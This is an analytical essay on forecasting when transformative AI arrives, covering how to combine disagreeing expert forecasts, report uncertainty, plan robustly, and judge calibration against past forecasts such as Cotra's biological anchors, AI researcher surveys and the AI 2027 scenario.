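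Ord illustrates the disagreement with forecasts by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI. In early 2025 Amodei expected AI to become smarter than almost all humans at almost all things, most likely in 2026 or 2027. Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work was 2045. These are different events, and the second also requires employers to adopt the technology.

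*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a review of the field for the research organisation RAND. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers checked and revised it. The review distinguishes when a capability first exists from when people widely use it and when it visibly changes the economy. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. American factories took two to four decades to get sector-wide productivity gains from electricity, though software spreads much faster.

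Forecasting sites need questions that someone can eventually settle, so they define AGI by a list of specific tests. Sarma and colleagues think this narrower definition probably makes the sites' dates earlier than those in expert surveys.

So some of the disagreement is only apparent, and a forecaster shouldn't widen a distribution because of it. But much of the disagreement is real. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil all forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, and their medians still differed widely. Sarma and colleagues also note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

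### Whether the experts are equals

Suppose you give AC a 90% chance of arriving by 2030 and an equally good judge gives it 20%. If you weight the two views equally, your forecast becomes 55%. For it to be 80%, you would have to be 86% sure that yours is the better view.

That might be reasonable if you know something the other person doesn't. METR's researchers saw data from inside Anthropic that Erdil presumably hasn't seen. But the best-informed people often work for AI companies, which gain more from some forecasts than from others. It's also unclear what kind of expertise counts. AI researchers know the technology, while professional forecasters have practice at giving probabilities, and Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each group's AGI forecasts.

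Forecasters and AI companies also share social networks and incentives, so their views aren't independent and they can make the same mistakes. This supports Ord's conclusion, because if everyone can be wrong together, the truth may lie outside the range of expert opinion. But ten forecasters who read one another's work don't provide ten separate reasons to move towards their view.

Published forecasts are harder to combine when forecasters have already adjusted their estimates towards one another's, because a reader who averages them defers a second time. Forecasters could avoid this by publishing two figures, one from their own reasoning and one that also takes other people's views into account.

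I accept the second premise for most readers, because they have no good way to tell which expert is right. It is weaker for someone who has examined the evidence in detail and can point to a specific mistake in the opposing view. Ord's premises support a distribution wider than most individual forecasts, but they don't settle how wide. For example, they don't show that the 90th percentile should be a century away rather than forty years.

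### Can new evidence justify narrowing?

Kokotajlo's distribution no longer supports Ord's observation as well as it did. By August 2026 his 80% interval for AC was only a little over three years wide, though AC is an easier milestone than TED-AI. Halstead's and Lifland's intervals were still decades wide, but both also moved to much earlier dates in November.

Forecasters can make such a revision even when experts disagree. Bayes' rule can update a broad distribution like any other, and evidence narrows it if that evidence is much more likely under some arrival dates than under others. The table updates Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast for TED-AI on the news that progress at Anthropic has doubled, using two invented readings of that news. On the strong reading, the news was four times as likely if TED-AI arrives by January 2029 as if it arrives after January 2033, and twice as likely if it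 arrives in between. On the weak reading, those ratios are 1.5 and 1.2.

| TED-AI arrives | Before the news | Strong reading | Weak reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| By January 2029 | 28% | 51% | 35% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 32% | 35% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 6% | 11% |
| Later, or never | 24% | 11% | 20% |

The strong reading brings the median forward into the current presidential term, but the 90th percentile is still after January 2037. Evidence of rapid AI progress can make early dates much more likely without ruling out a long delay, because an obstacle could still appear just before the milestone. The November forecasts are compatible with this, since a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 leaves at least 35% for later outcomes, which could be spread over decades.

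The two readings also show how the disagreement can continue despite new evidence. If the experts who expected later dates have seen METR's report and consider it weak evidence, Ord's argument also applies to how much weight to give it. The agreement within the AI Futures Project doesn't settle this, because its members work together and used the same calculations.

### Planning mainly for early dates

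Ord wants people to plan for the whole distribution of possible arrival dates. A book about AI, for example, takes about five years from planning to having a real effect. If there is a one in five chance of transformative AI in that time, the project keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. New research fields, organisations and movements also take years to produce results but can grow enormously. Ord suspects that the world prepares too little for early arrival, while people who already work on AI risk may neglect projects that need five years or more.

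One reply is that planning should still focus on early dates, even if the distribution is broad. Each hour of work may matter more if AI arrives early, because fewer people are working on the problem now, the near future is easier to plan for, and a sudden transition is more dangerous. Suppose there is a 20% chance of early arrival, and work aimed at either case is useless in the other. Early-focused work is then the better choice only if it is more than four times as valuable after an early arrival as late-focused work is after a late one. If early-focused work would keep half the value of late-focused work after a late arrival, it only has to be more than twice as valuable.

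Both positions are consistent with Ord's forecast, so the disagreement is about how useful different kinds of work are. The forecast still matters, because someone who gives TED-AI a 65% chance of arriving before 2028 can expect a five-year project that TED-AI would make pointless to keep at most 35% of its value.

### Two ways to pool forecasts

A reader who takes several experts seriously has to combine their numbers somehow. Suppose three experts give AC a 1%, 50% and 50% chance of arriving by some date. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities is

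(1% + 50% + 50%)/3 ≈ 34%

The geometric mean of the odds starts from odds of 1/99, 1 and 1. It multiplies them and takes the cube root, which gives

(1/99 × 1 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.216

and 0.216/1.216 ≈ 18%. This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds. If preparing for AC cost $10 million and would save $50 million should AC arrive by that date, the preparation would be worth buying at 34% but not at 18%.

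The two methods differ most in how they treat a confident dissenter. In this table, the other two experts stay at 50%.

| Dissenter's probability | Mean of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37% | 32% |
| 1% | 34% | 18% |
| 0.01% | 33% | 4% |
| One in a million | 33% | 1% |

With the arithmetic mean, the dissenter can't pull the result below a third, however confident they are. With the geometric mean, they can pull it as close to zero as they like by giving a small enough probability, no matter how many colleagues disagree. That much influence is appropriate if the dissenter has seen a signed agreement to stop training large models, but not if they are overconfident.

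*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a LessWrong post, defends combining forecasts by taking the arithmetic mean of their probabilities. This method is correct if one expert has the right answer, the others add nothing, and you don't know which one is right. The same reasoning applies to models with incompatible assumptions, such as exponential and superexponential growth.

The post also shows that the geometric mean of odds can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose that AC must arrive early, in the middle or late, and that three experts each give 50% to a different period and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of the odds gives each period about 32.5%, for a total of about 97.5%. We could scale the results up to 100%, but then the probability of early arrival would depend on whether we had asked about the other two periods separately.

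An advantage of the geometric mean is that it gives the same result whether we pool the experts' forecasts before or after an update. If new evidence triples everyone's odds in the first example, the result is 39% either way. With the arithmetic mean, pooling first gives 60%, but updating first gives 51%. The mismatch disappears if we also shift weight towards the experts whose forecasts made the evidence more likely, but people who use a simple average usually forget to do this.

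Some commenters on the post give further support for the geometric mean. One simulated experts who watched the same evidence unfold but stopped at different times, and found that averaging log odds worked better because the experts with more extreme forecasts had usually seen more of it. Commenters also report that log odds and medians have beaten average probabilities on yes-or-no questions at the forecasting site Metaculus. Those questions had known answers, though, and the result may not hold for AGI timelines.

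Sometimes neither average is right. If everyone starts at 50% and two experts find independent evidence that moves each of them to 25%, each has found 3 to 1 evidence against. Together the evidence is 9 to 1 against, so the combined probability should be 10%, which is lower than either expert's.

Ord's conclusion also depends on how we combine the forecasts. Suppose two forecasters have lognormal distributions with σ = 0.5, and their medians are 3 and 20 years. An arithmetic average of the distributions has an 80% interval from 2 to 30 years. A geometric average of the probabilities for each date, scaled to add up to 100%, has an interval from 4 to 15 years, which on a logarithmic scale is no wider than either forecaster's own. Both averages have a median of 7.7 years. So disagreement widens the combined forecast only if we treat the experts' views as rivals, one of which may be right, rather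 than as partial views to blend. Ord treats them as rivals, and suggests that mixing the distributions of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil is a reasonable choice.

That seems the better approach for AI timelines, because forecasters often disagree about the basic shape of progress. But the mixture's median can mislead. In this example, the median falls between 5.7 and 10.5 years, when neither forecaster expects AI to arrive, and the mixture gives that whole period only a 9% chance.

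In a review of timelines from around 2023, Epoch AI combined five models using a weighted arithmetic average, which gave a median of 2089, and five judgement-based forecasts using a weighted geometric average, which gave a median of 2045. The inputs differed too, so the pooling methods don't explain the whole gap. But Epoch found that the combined model forecast was even more sensitive to the pooling method than to the weights, so anyone who publishes a pooled forecast should say how they calculated it.

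### One forecast in several formats

Forecasters also have to decide how to report what they believe. The table uses the invented forecast from the beginning, whose most likely year was 2028.

| Format | What the reader gets | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely year | 2028 | It will happen in 2028, although the chance is only 20% |
| Median | Mid-2030 | It will happen within a year or so of 2030 |
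| 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles | February 2028, mid-2030, end of 2045 | It can't happen outside this range, or every year inside it is equally likely |
| The same, plus the 25th and 75th | Adds November 2028 and September 2034 | As above, and more readers give up |
| Probability by a date | 44% by the end of 2029 | It won't happen by then, because 44% is less than half |

Five percentiles are a good compromise for most written forecasts. They show that half the probability falls within six years, even though the 80% interval is almost eighteen years wide. A full graph conveys more, but readers notice the peak first, and the peak of a skewed distribution can come well before the median. For a particular decision, the best format is often the probability by the relevant date, which is why Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast into presidential terms.

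### How the press misread "2027"

The coverage of *AI 2027* shows how reporting a single year in place of a distribution can misrepresent a forecast. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecasts, and other outlets repeated the story. In Croatia, the headline of tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?* ("AI apocalypse postponed?") said that Kokotajlo had warned of the end of the world by 2027 and then moved the deadline. The article itself explains that 2027 was the team's most likely date, but not the only one, for fully autonomous coding, and that humanity's destruction came in 2030, in one possible ending. In Romania, HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) also reported that the scenario was only one possibility, but opened by saying that Kokotajlo had given humanity extra time.

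In *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complained about the English-language coverage. Some articles implied that the group had been confident about 2027, and compared the year it had previously considered most likely with a new median, or with the new model's output when every input was set to its median. Several credited Kokotajlo with a date that the group's website had calculated from Lifland's inputs.

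Comparing a mode with a median can make an unchanged forecast look delayed. A journalist who reported the invented forecast's mode, 2028, one year and its median, 2030, the next would wrongly announce a two-year delay. Kokotajlo's forecast did change, but comparing medians gives a smaller shift than the headlines suggested: his median for AGI moved from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030 in January 2026.

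The group is partly to blame, because it put a year in the title of its scenario and, as it admits, didn't report its old medians or new modes very prominently. It has since added a paragraph about its uncertainty to the scenario's foreword and made Kokotajlo's inputs the default on its website. But it titled its November update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Readers who see only that title will again expect the event in 2027, and Ord warns that when a named year passes uneventfully, people dismiss everyone who mentioned it.

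### Conditions and reserved probability

The November title also leaves out the condition that Lifland and colleagues attached to their forecast, that there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. Suppose a forecaster gives SAR a 60% chance in 2027 on that assumption, sees a 25% chance of a slowdown, and thinks SAR would then have only a 10% chance. The unconditional probability is

0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10% = 47.5%

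so "likely" becomes slightly less likely than not.

Conditional forecasts are useful because they separate a technical question from a political one. They also avoid the problem that an alarming forecast could help bring about the slowdown that makes it wrong. Sarma and colleagues recommend going further and forecasting how the dates would change under different policies. A government can't tell from a 20% chance of AGI by some date whether anything it does would change that chance. Journalists and readers may drop the condition, so forecasters should put the unconditional figure next to the conditional one.

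A forecaster can also reserve some probability for "none of my models". If the models together give AC a 60% chance by 2030 and the forecaster reserves 20%, the models account for 0.8 × 60% = 48%. The reserved part could add between 0 and 20 points, so the probability of AC by 2030 lies between 48% and 68%. This range shows the forecaster's doubt about the models, but readers may take the reserved 20% as the chance that AC never arrives, or ignore it and quote the 60%. The forecaster can prevent this by also giving a best guess of the chance of AC by 2030 if none of the models is right, which is the fallback probability in Ord's earlier formula.

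### Ranges of probabilities

Some philosophers think a person with little evidence should have an imprecise credence, meaning a set of probabilities rather than a single one. For example, someone might believe that the chance of AC by 2030 is between 30% and 70% without believing that it is any particular number in that range.

The main argument for giving a range of probabilities is that vague evidence doesn't justify a precise belief. Nothing we know about AI supports 47% over 48%. Another argument comes from choosing between two bets, one that pays $100 if AC arrives by 2030 and one that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads. Suppose you can't decide between them. If you thought AC had exactly a 50% chance, raising the first prize to $101 should make you prefer the first bet. Many people would still be undecided, which suggests that their belief was never exactly 50%.

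Critics answer that people have to act, and they may not be able to decide what to do from a range. For example, one project might gain $15 million if AC arrives by 2030 and lose $10 million if it doesn't, while a second gains $15 million if AC doesn't arrive by then and loses $10 million if it does. If the forecast probability ranges from 30% to 70%, the first project loses $2.5 million on average at the low end, and the second loses the same amount at the high end. A funder who rejects any project that loses money on average at either end will reject both, although funding both guarantees a profit of $5 million. Defenders of ranges reply that the funder should judge the two projects together, but real choices often come one at a time.

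Using a range of probabilities also makes it hard to learn from evidence. If evidence triples the odds, a range of 10% to 90% becomes 25% to 96%, which is only slightly narrower. A range of 0% to 100% never changes, so a person who starts from complete ignorance can't learn anything. The ends of the range are hard to justify too. If the evidence can't support exactly 50%, it's not obvious how it could support exactly 30% and 70%.

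*Average probabilities, not log odds* offers another explanation for why people hesitate to bet. Someone might bet on an event at a price that implies 1%, bet against it at a price that implies 10%, and refuse everything in between. Refusing can be sensible even for someone with a precise belief, because a stranger who offers a bet may know something they don't. The post proposes averaging the probabilities the person might hold after learning what the stranger knows.

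The critics have the better case when it comes to making decisions, but a single number does hide how easily it could change. A forecaster can report that separately. For example, "45%, and I expect next year's evidence to move me to about 20% or about 70%" gives a number to act on and also shows how fragile it is. (The two outcomes have to be equally likely here, since their average must be 45%.)

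Readers may also confuse different kinds of range. The 35% to 65% range for TED-AI before 2028 is the spread of several forecasters' estimates, not one person's imprecise credence or a confidence interval.

### Scenarios and plans that work across them

Scenarios show how events might lead to one another and what decisions people would face along the way, which probabilities can't. But a vivid story seems more likely than it is. Publishing several together makes it harder to mistake any one for a prediction. CFG, which published a set in 2025, began by identifying 25 factors that could shape the path of AI, a method it compares to the one climate scientists use for their emissions scenarios.

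Sarma and colleagues suggest treating AGI forecasts the way defence planners treat possible wars. Planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. The aim is a plan that works reasonably well in every plausible case. The table below gives three plans invented scores from 0 to 10.

| Plan | AC arrives early | In the middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency programme now | 10 | 4 | 1 |
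| Slow build-up | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Build testing capacity now, expand it on warning signs | 7 | 7 | 8 |

If the middle and late cases are equally likely, the third plan has the highest average score whenever the chance of early arrival is between 20% and 62.5%. If a government's experts disagree but all their estimates fall in that range, it can adopt the plan without settling the argument. It would need a better forecast only if some experts it trusted gave estimates outside the range.

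Robust plans still have drawbacks. Sarma and colleagues point out that money spent on speculative dangers isn't available for present ones, and that premature regulation can favour large companies over small ones. They also acknowledge that some preparations they recommend would come too late if AGI arrived within a few years.

The third plan also depends on recognising the warning signs in time. Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing long timelines when AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, or when it has substantially automated more than half of AI research. They advise against automatic responses, because AI has already passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and policy changed little. If "several weeks" means at least 80 working hours, METR's figure of 27 hours would reach that threshold after about 1.6 more doublings, in less than six months at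 the current pace. An agency that reviews its plans once a year could notice the sign months after it appeared.

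## What past forecasts show about calibration

Forecasters can also judge how wide their distributions should be by looking at how earlier forecasts turned out. AC, SAR and AGI have not arrived, so the past forecasts that can be checked are about smaller things, such as test scores, competitions and revenue.

### The logarithmic score

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. About 20% of the events given a 20% chance should happen, and about 80% of outcomes should fall inside the 80% intervals. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but you can't use their forecasts to tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

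The logarithmic score rewards both calibration and informativeness. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

score = ln(p)

A forecaster who gave the actual outcome a 100% chance scores 0, one who gave it 50% scores −0.69, and one who gave it 10% scores −2.30. Exaggerating lowers the expected score. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance expects to score −0.61 by saying 70% and −0.76 by saying 90%.

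### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts on the risks it covered, and the others were superforecasters, most of whom had finished in the top 2% of an earlier forecasting contest. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. According to FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%, so their log scores are −3.77 and −2.45.

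Both scores are poor, but one event is weak evidence about calibration. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave each of 38 independent events a 2.3% chance would see at least one happen 59% of the time. People also discuss the olympiad question because its answer was surprising, which makes it a biased sample of the tournament's questions.

Three AI benchmarks also came due, and both groups had underestimated progress on all of them.

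| Result | Superforecasters | Score | Domain experts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | −3.77 | 8.6% | −2.45 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | −2.38 | 21.4% | −1.54 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | −2.63 | 25% | −1.39 |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | −1.60 | 43.5% | −0.83 |

The olympiad result was 3.7 times as likely under the experts' forecast as under the superforecasters'. All four results depended on how fast language models improved, so we can't multiply their likelihood ratios as if they were independent, which would give 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. The last three results add much less evidence than that calculation assumes. With a correlation of 0.6 between questions, averaging four is about as informative as averaging 1.4 independent ones.

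The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. So the participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't clearly beat the algorithm that extended the trend.

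### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasts, surveyed 352 AI researchers in 2016 and repeated the questions with a mostly new group in 2022. Each survey asked when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay or folding laundry. In 2023, Alexander graded both surveys in *Through a Glass Darkly*, with the help of judges.

The 2016 researchers did well. Of the milestones that Alexander could grade, they predicted six too early and six too late, and only one result fell outside their 90% range. The 2022 researchers did much worse. Nine milestones arrived earlier than they expected and none later, and eight of the nine came at dates they had given less than a 10% chance.

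The count of nine to none exaggerates the bias. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so no milestone could have been late when Alexander graded it in 2023. The eight extreme surprises are better evidence. If the researchers had been calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones should have arrived that early. But ChatGPT, released three months after the survey, accounted for five of the nine early arrivals, so the surprises were not independent. Three more had happened before the survey went out, including an AI beating top poker players in 2019, which the researchers predicted for 2027.

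Alexander suspects that many respondents picked a reasonable-sounding number of years from the present. The two surveys were six years apart, and the typical predicted date moved three years later between them. If people always say "about five years away", their forecasts will look good when the event happens to be five years away and bad when it is a month away. Researchers could also barely predict the order in which AI would do the tasks, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual orders.

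Practised forecasters seem to do better than this, but they may still do worse on AI than on other subjects. On Metaculus, the combined forecasts beat Laplace's rule by 0.88 points on 56 questions about AI and by 1.25 points on all 1,373 questions in the sample, though the AI questions may have been harder. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four platforms, which found that forecasts were well calibrated overall but systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas.

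### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey about AI progress in the coming year. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with what happened. The starting scores below include OpenAI's o3 model where it had set a new record.

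| Question | Start | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
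| Americans who call technology the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. Of the others, some were too high and some too low, and the revenue forecast was the furthest off. An outdated starting figure explains part of that error, since the companies' revenue had already reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. But even the highest growth rate that many respondents mentioned, threefold a year, would have raised it to only $19 billion.

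Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of its models' dangers. They put the chance of a rise at 60% for hacking, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and all three happened. Their average log score was −0.72, slightly worse than the −0.69 they would have got by answering 50% each time.

FRI now runs a standing panel that answers new questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts, who include highly cited computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer. For many quantities, panelists give a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile. About half the total variation in the experts' forecasts came from each expert's uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts, so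 a typical expert's distribution is noticeably narrower than the panel's combined one.

Few of the panel's questions have come due, but several early results came faster than the medians:

- In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that this meant solving 5 problems out of 15, so the score is a rough one.
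- The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2027. Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem. A 10% forecast scores −2.30.
- In the spring of 2026, experts expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5. METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey had even closed, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes.

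Going from 1.5 hours in late April to 3.4 hours in December takes 1.2 doublings, or one every seven months, which was METR's older estimate of the trend. At the faster pace METR had reported in January, the horizon would have reached nearly six hours by December. The experts' median matches an extension of a trend line that was a year out of date, though they may have had reasons to expect a slowdown.

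The panel also forecast when AI would beat superforecasters' benchmark score. Superforecasters expected this by 2028, experts by 2030 and the public by 2033. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the gap had probably closed. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human score dates from a single exercise in 2024. But Metaculus compares AI systems with people on the same current questions, and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found only a tiny and statistically insignificant lead for a team of ten professionals. The panel forecast when AI would beat the superforecasters' score, not match it, so 2028 could still be about right.

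### Forecasts of faster research and powerful AI

In August 2025, METR and FRI asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how likely a threefold acceleration of AI progress was before 2029. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* defined this as effective compute growing as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median probability was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

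METR later found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, but this doesn't settle the question, because METR looked at one company, measured mostly test scores, and used a later baseline. The last two-year period that could count begins in January 2027. If the pace then were twice the 2018–2024 rate and rose steadily to four times that rate by the end of 2028, it would average three times that rate and the answer would be yes. Superforecasters gave this outcome an 8% chance, and it now requires continued acceleration but no sudden jump. There were so few participants, though, that a different group might have given quite different medians.

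In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives a test for this forecast. Powerful AI should be able to automate almost all AI research, almost all remote scientific research at a typical company, and most white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the forecast has failed. Ryan Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, and interpreted Anthropic's forecast as a chance of about 50%.

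If powerful AI doesn't arrive in time, Greenblatt will score −0.06 and Anthropic −0.69, a likelihood ratio of only 1.9 in Greenblatt's favour. If it does arrive, the ratio will be more than 8 in Anthropic's favour. So a miss by Anthropic should lower readers' trust in its forecasts only slightly, unless it follows other misses.

Greenblatt therefore worked out intermediate milestones. To reach powerful AI by March 2027, AI would have to speed up research engineers about fivefold by September 2026 and fully automate their work by December. METR found in the autumn that AI still mostly assisted Anthropic's researchers, so progress is behind that schedule. But it is ahead of the trend Greenblatt compared the schedule with, which implied an 80% horizon of three hours by the end of 2026. Mythos Preview passed three hours in May.

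### Why the biological anchors forecast came out late

The best-studied long-range forecast is Cotra's 2020 estimate, which put the median date for transformative AI at around 2050. She estimated how much computation training such a system would take, using five kinds of biological comparison, including the human brain and the whole of evolution. She then estimated how fast effective compute was growing and calculated when there would be enough.

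Much of Cotra's forecast has held up. Astral Codex Ten credits Cotra with foreseeing that more computing power would drive progress, and with closely predicting company spending and the price of computation. The biological comparisons, which critics attacked most, mattered less than they seemed to because the highest and lowest estimates roughly cancelled out.

The growth rate was the main problem. The table compares the yearly growth Cotra and Davidson assumed with later estimates based on Epoch AI's data. The first figure for computing power follows from the other two in its column.

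| | Assumed | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Suppose AI in 2020 needed a trillion times more effective compute. At the assumed growth rate of 3.6 times a year, this takes 12/log₁₀ 3.6 ≈ 22 years. At the rate estimated later, it takes 12 years. Correcting only the estimate for computing power gives 18 years, while correcting only the estimate for algorithms gives 13. The real model was more complicated, but this example shows why most of the error came from the estimate for algorithms.

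Cotra had relied mainly on one paper about image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 model had halved every 16 months. She thought progress towards transformative AI would be slower, since researchers couldn't optimise for it directly. Her 30% a year amounts to halving about every 32 months, whereas the later estimate implies about every 8. Her adjustment went in the wrong direction, and the evidence was also misleading, because efficiency had improved faster on hard tasks than on the easy one in the paper. Cotra said at the time that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

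The late median came mostly from wrong parameter values, since updating those values alone moves Davidson's version of the model to about 2030. That date is still a forecast, so it shows only that the model can match current opinion. The original forecast was also too narrow, partly because of the model's structure. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised the model for using fixed values for quantities such as algorithmic progress. As a result, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median.

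A distribution for the halving time would have helped only if it had been wider than the range in the studies Cotra considered. Those studies suggested halving times between 13 and 36 months, which give 17 to 22 years in the simple calculation above. The later estimate implies 12 years. To include that, she would have had to allow for the possibility that all the studies measured the wrong kind of task.

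### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project has graded its AI 2027 scenario twice. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that quantitative measures were advancing at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. In August, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at about 70% to 90%. By then, 16 months after the scenario came out, events had reached the point predicted for 11 to 14 months after publication, so they were two to five months late.

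Forecasters who grade their own scenario choose which predictions to include, how to weight them and what counts as a success. Their grades are not always generous. The 65% grade was less favourable than an outsider's assessment in *Checking in on AI-2027*, which put progress only about a month behind in the autumn of 2025. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* is far harsher, because it compares the scenario with the length of tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. The grade depends heavily on which measure a reader thinks matters.

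Misjudging the starting point can also distort a forecast's grade. According to the AI Futures Project, the group's estimate of uplift at the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year. Suppose forecasters think uplift is 1.3 and predict it will reach 1.6 in a year, but it actually rises from 1.1 to 1.4. They predicted the size of the increase correctly, but measured from their original estimate, uplift rose by only 0.1, a third of what they predicted.

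A scenario also has no probabilities attached, so nobody can test its calibration. Many other public predictions have the same problem. The State of AI Report, an annual review, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its forecasts from 2018 to 2025. That 48% hit rate would suggest underconfidence if the report had given each event a 20% chance, and overconfidence if it had given each a 90% chance.

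### Errors of direction and errors of width

Forecasters can tell whether their forecasts need moving or widening by checking the percentile at which each outcome fell in their distribution. If five arrival dates fall at the 4th, 7th, 10th, 15th and 20th percentiles, the forecasts were too late, and moving them earlier would help. If the dates fall at the 2nd, 5th, 50th, 96th and 99th, the forecasts were about right on average but too narrow, so they need widening and moving them would not help.

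Academic experts and superforecasters have mostly expected AI progress later than it came, while company leaders have often expected it too early. Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by September 2025, and Redwood Research judged that this had not come true. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists three more misses of this kind, including claims that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site logs the most prominent predictions, so its record of one success in five is weak evidence about forecasters in general. But these cases rule out correcting AI forecasts by simply moving them all earlier.

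The direction of error can also differ within one person's forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Kokotajlo finished 41st of 413 in the 2025 survey. He did particularly well on hacking scores, which rose faster than most people expected, and worst on RE-Bench, where his forecast was too high.

Less evidence exists on whether forecast distributions are the right width, because most published results compare only medians with outcomes. The 2022 survey and Cotra's forecast both look too narrow on the early side. But both were also too late, and many outcomes will fall outside a distribution that is in the wrong place, even if its width is reasonable. Nobody can separate the two errors properly until forecasters publish whole distributions for many questions.

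### From next year's scores to milestones never reached

A forecaster's good record on one-year questions is only weak evidence that their date for AC or AGI is right. In FRI's tournament, forecasters' short-range accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks. In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. Cotra came third in that survey, but the long-range forecast she had published five years earlier now looks decades too late.

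One reason is that people who expect the same benchmark scores can disagree about what those scores mean. Epoch AI points out that Lifland and Erdil differ mainly over whether high scores bring AI close to replacing workers. Correct forecasts of next year's scores don't show which of them is right. Suppose 70% of people with sound long-range views do well on one-year questions, and 50% of those with unsound views do too. A good record then has a likelihood ratio of 1.4, which raises the probability that someone's long-range views are sound from 50% to only 58%.

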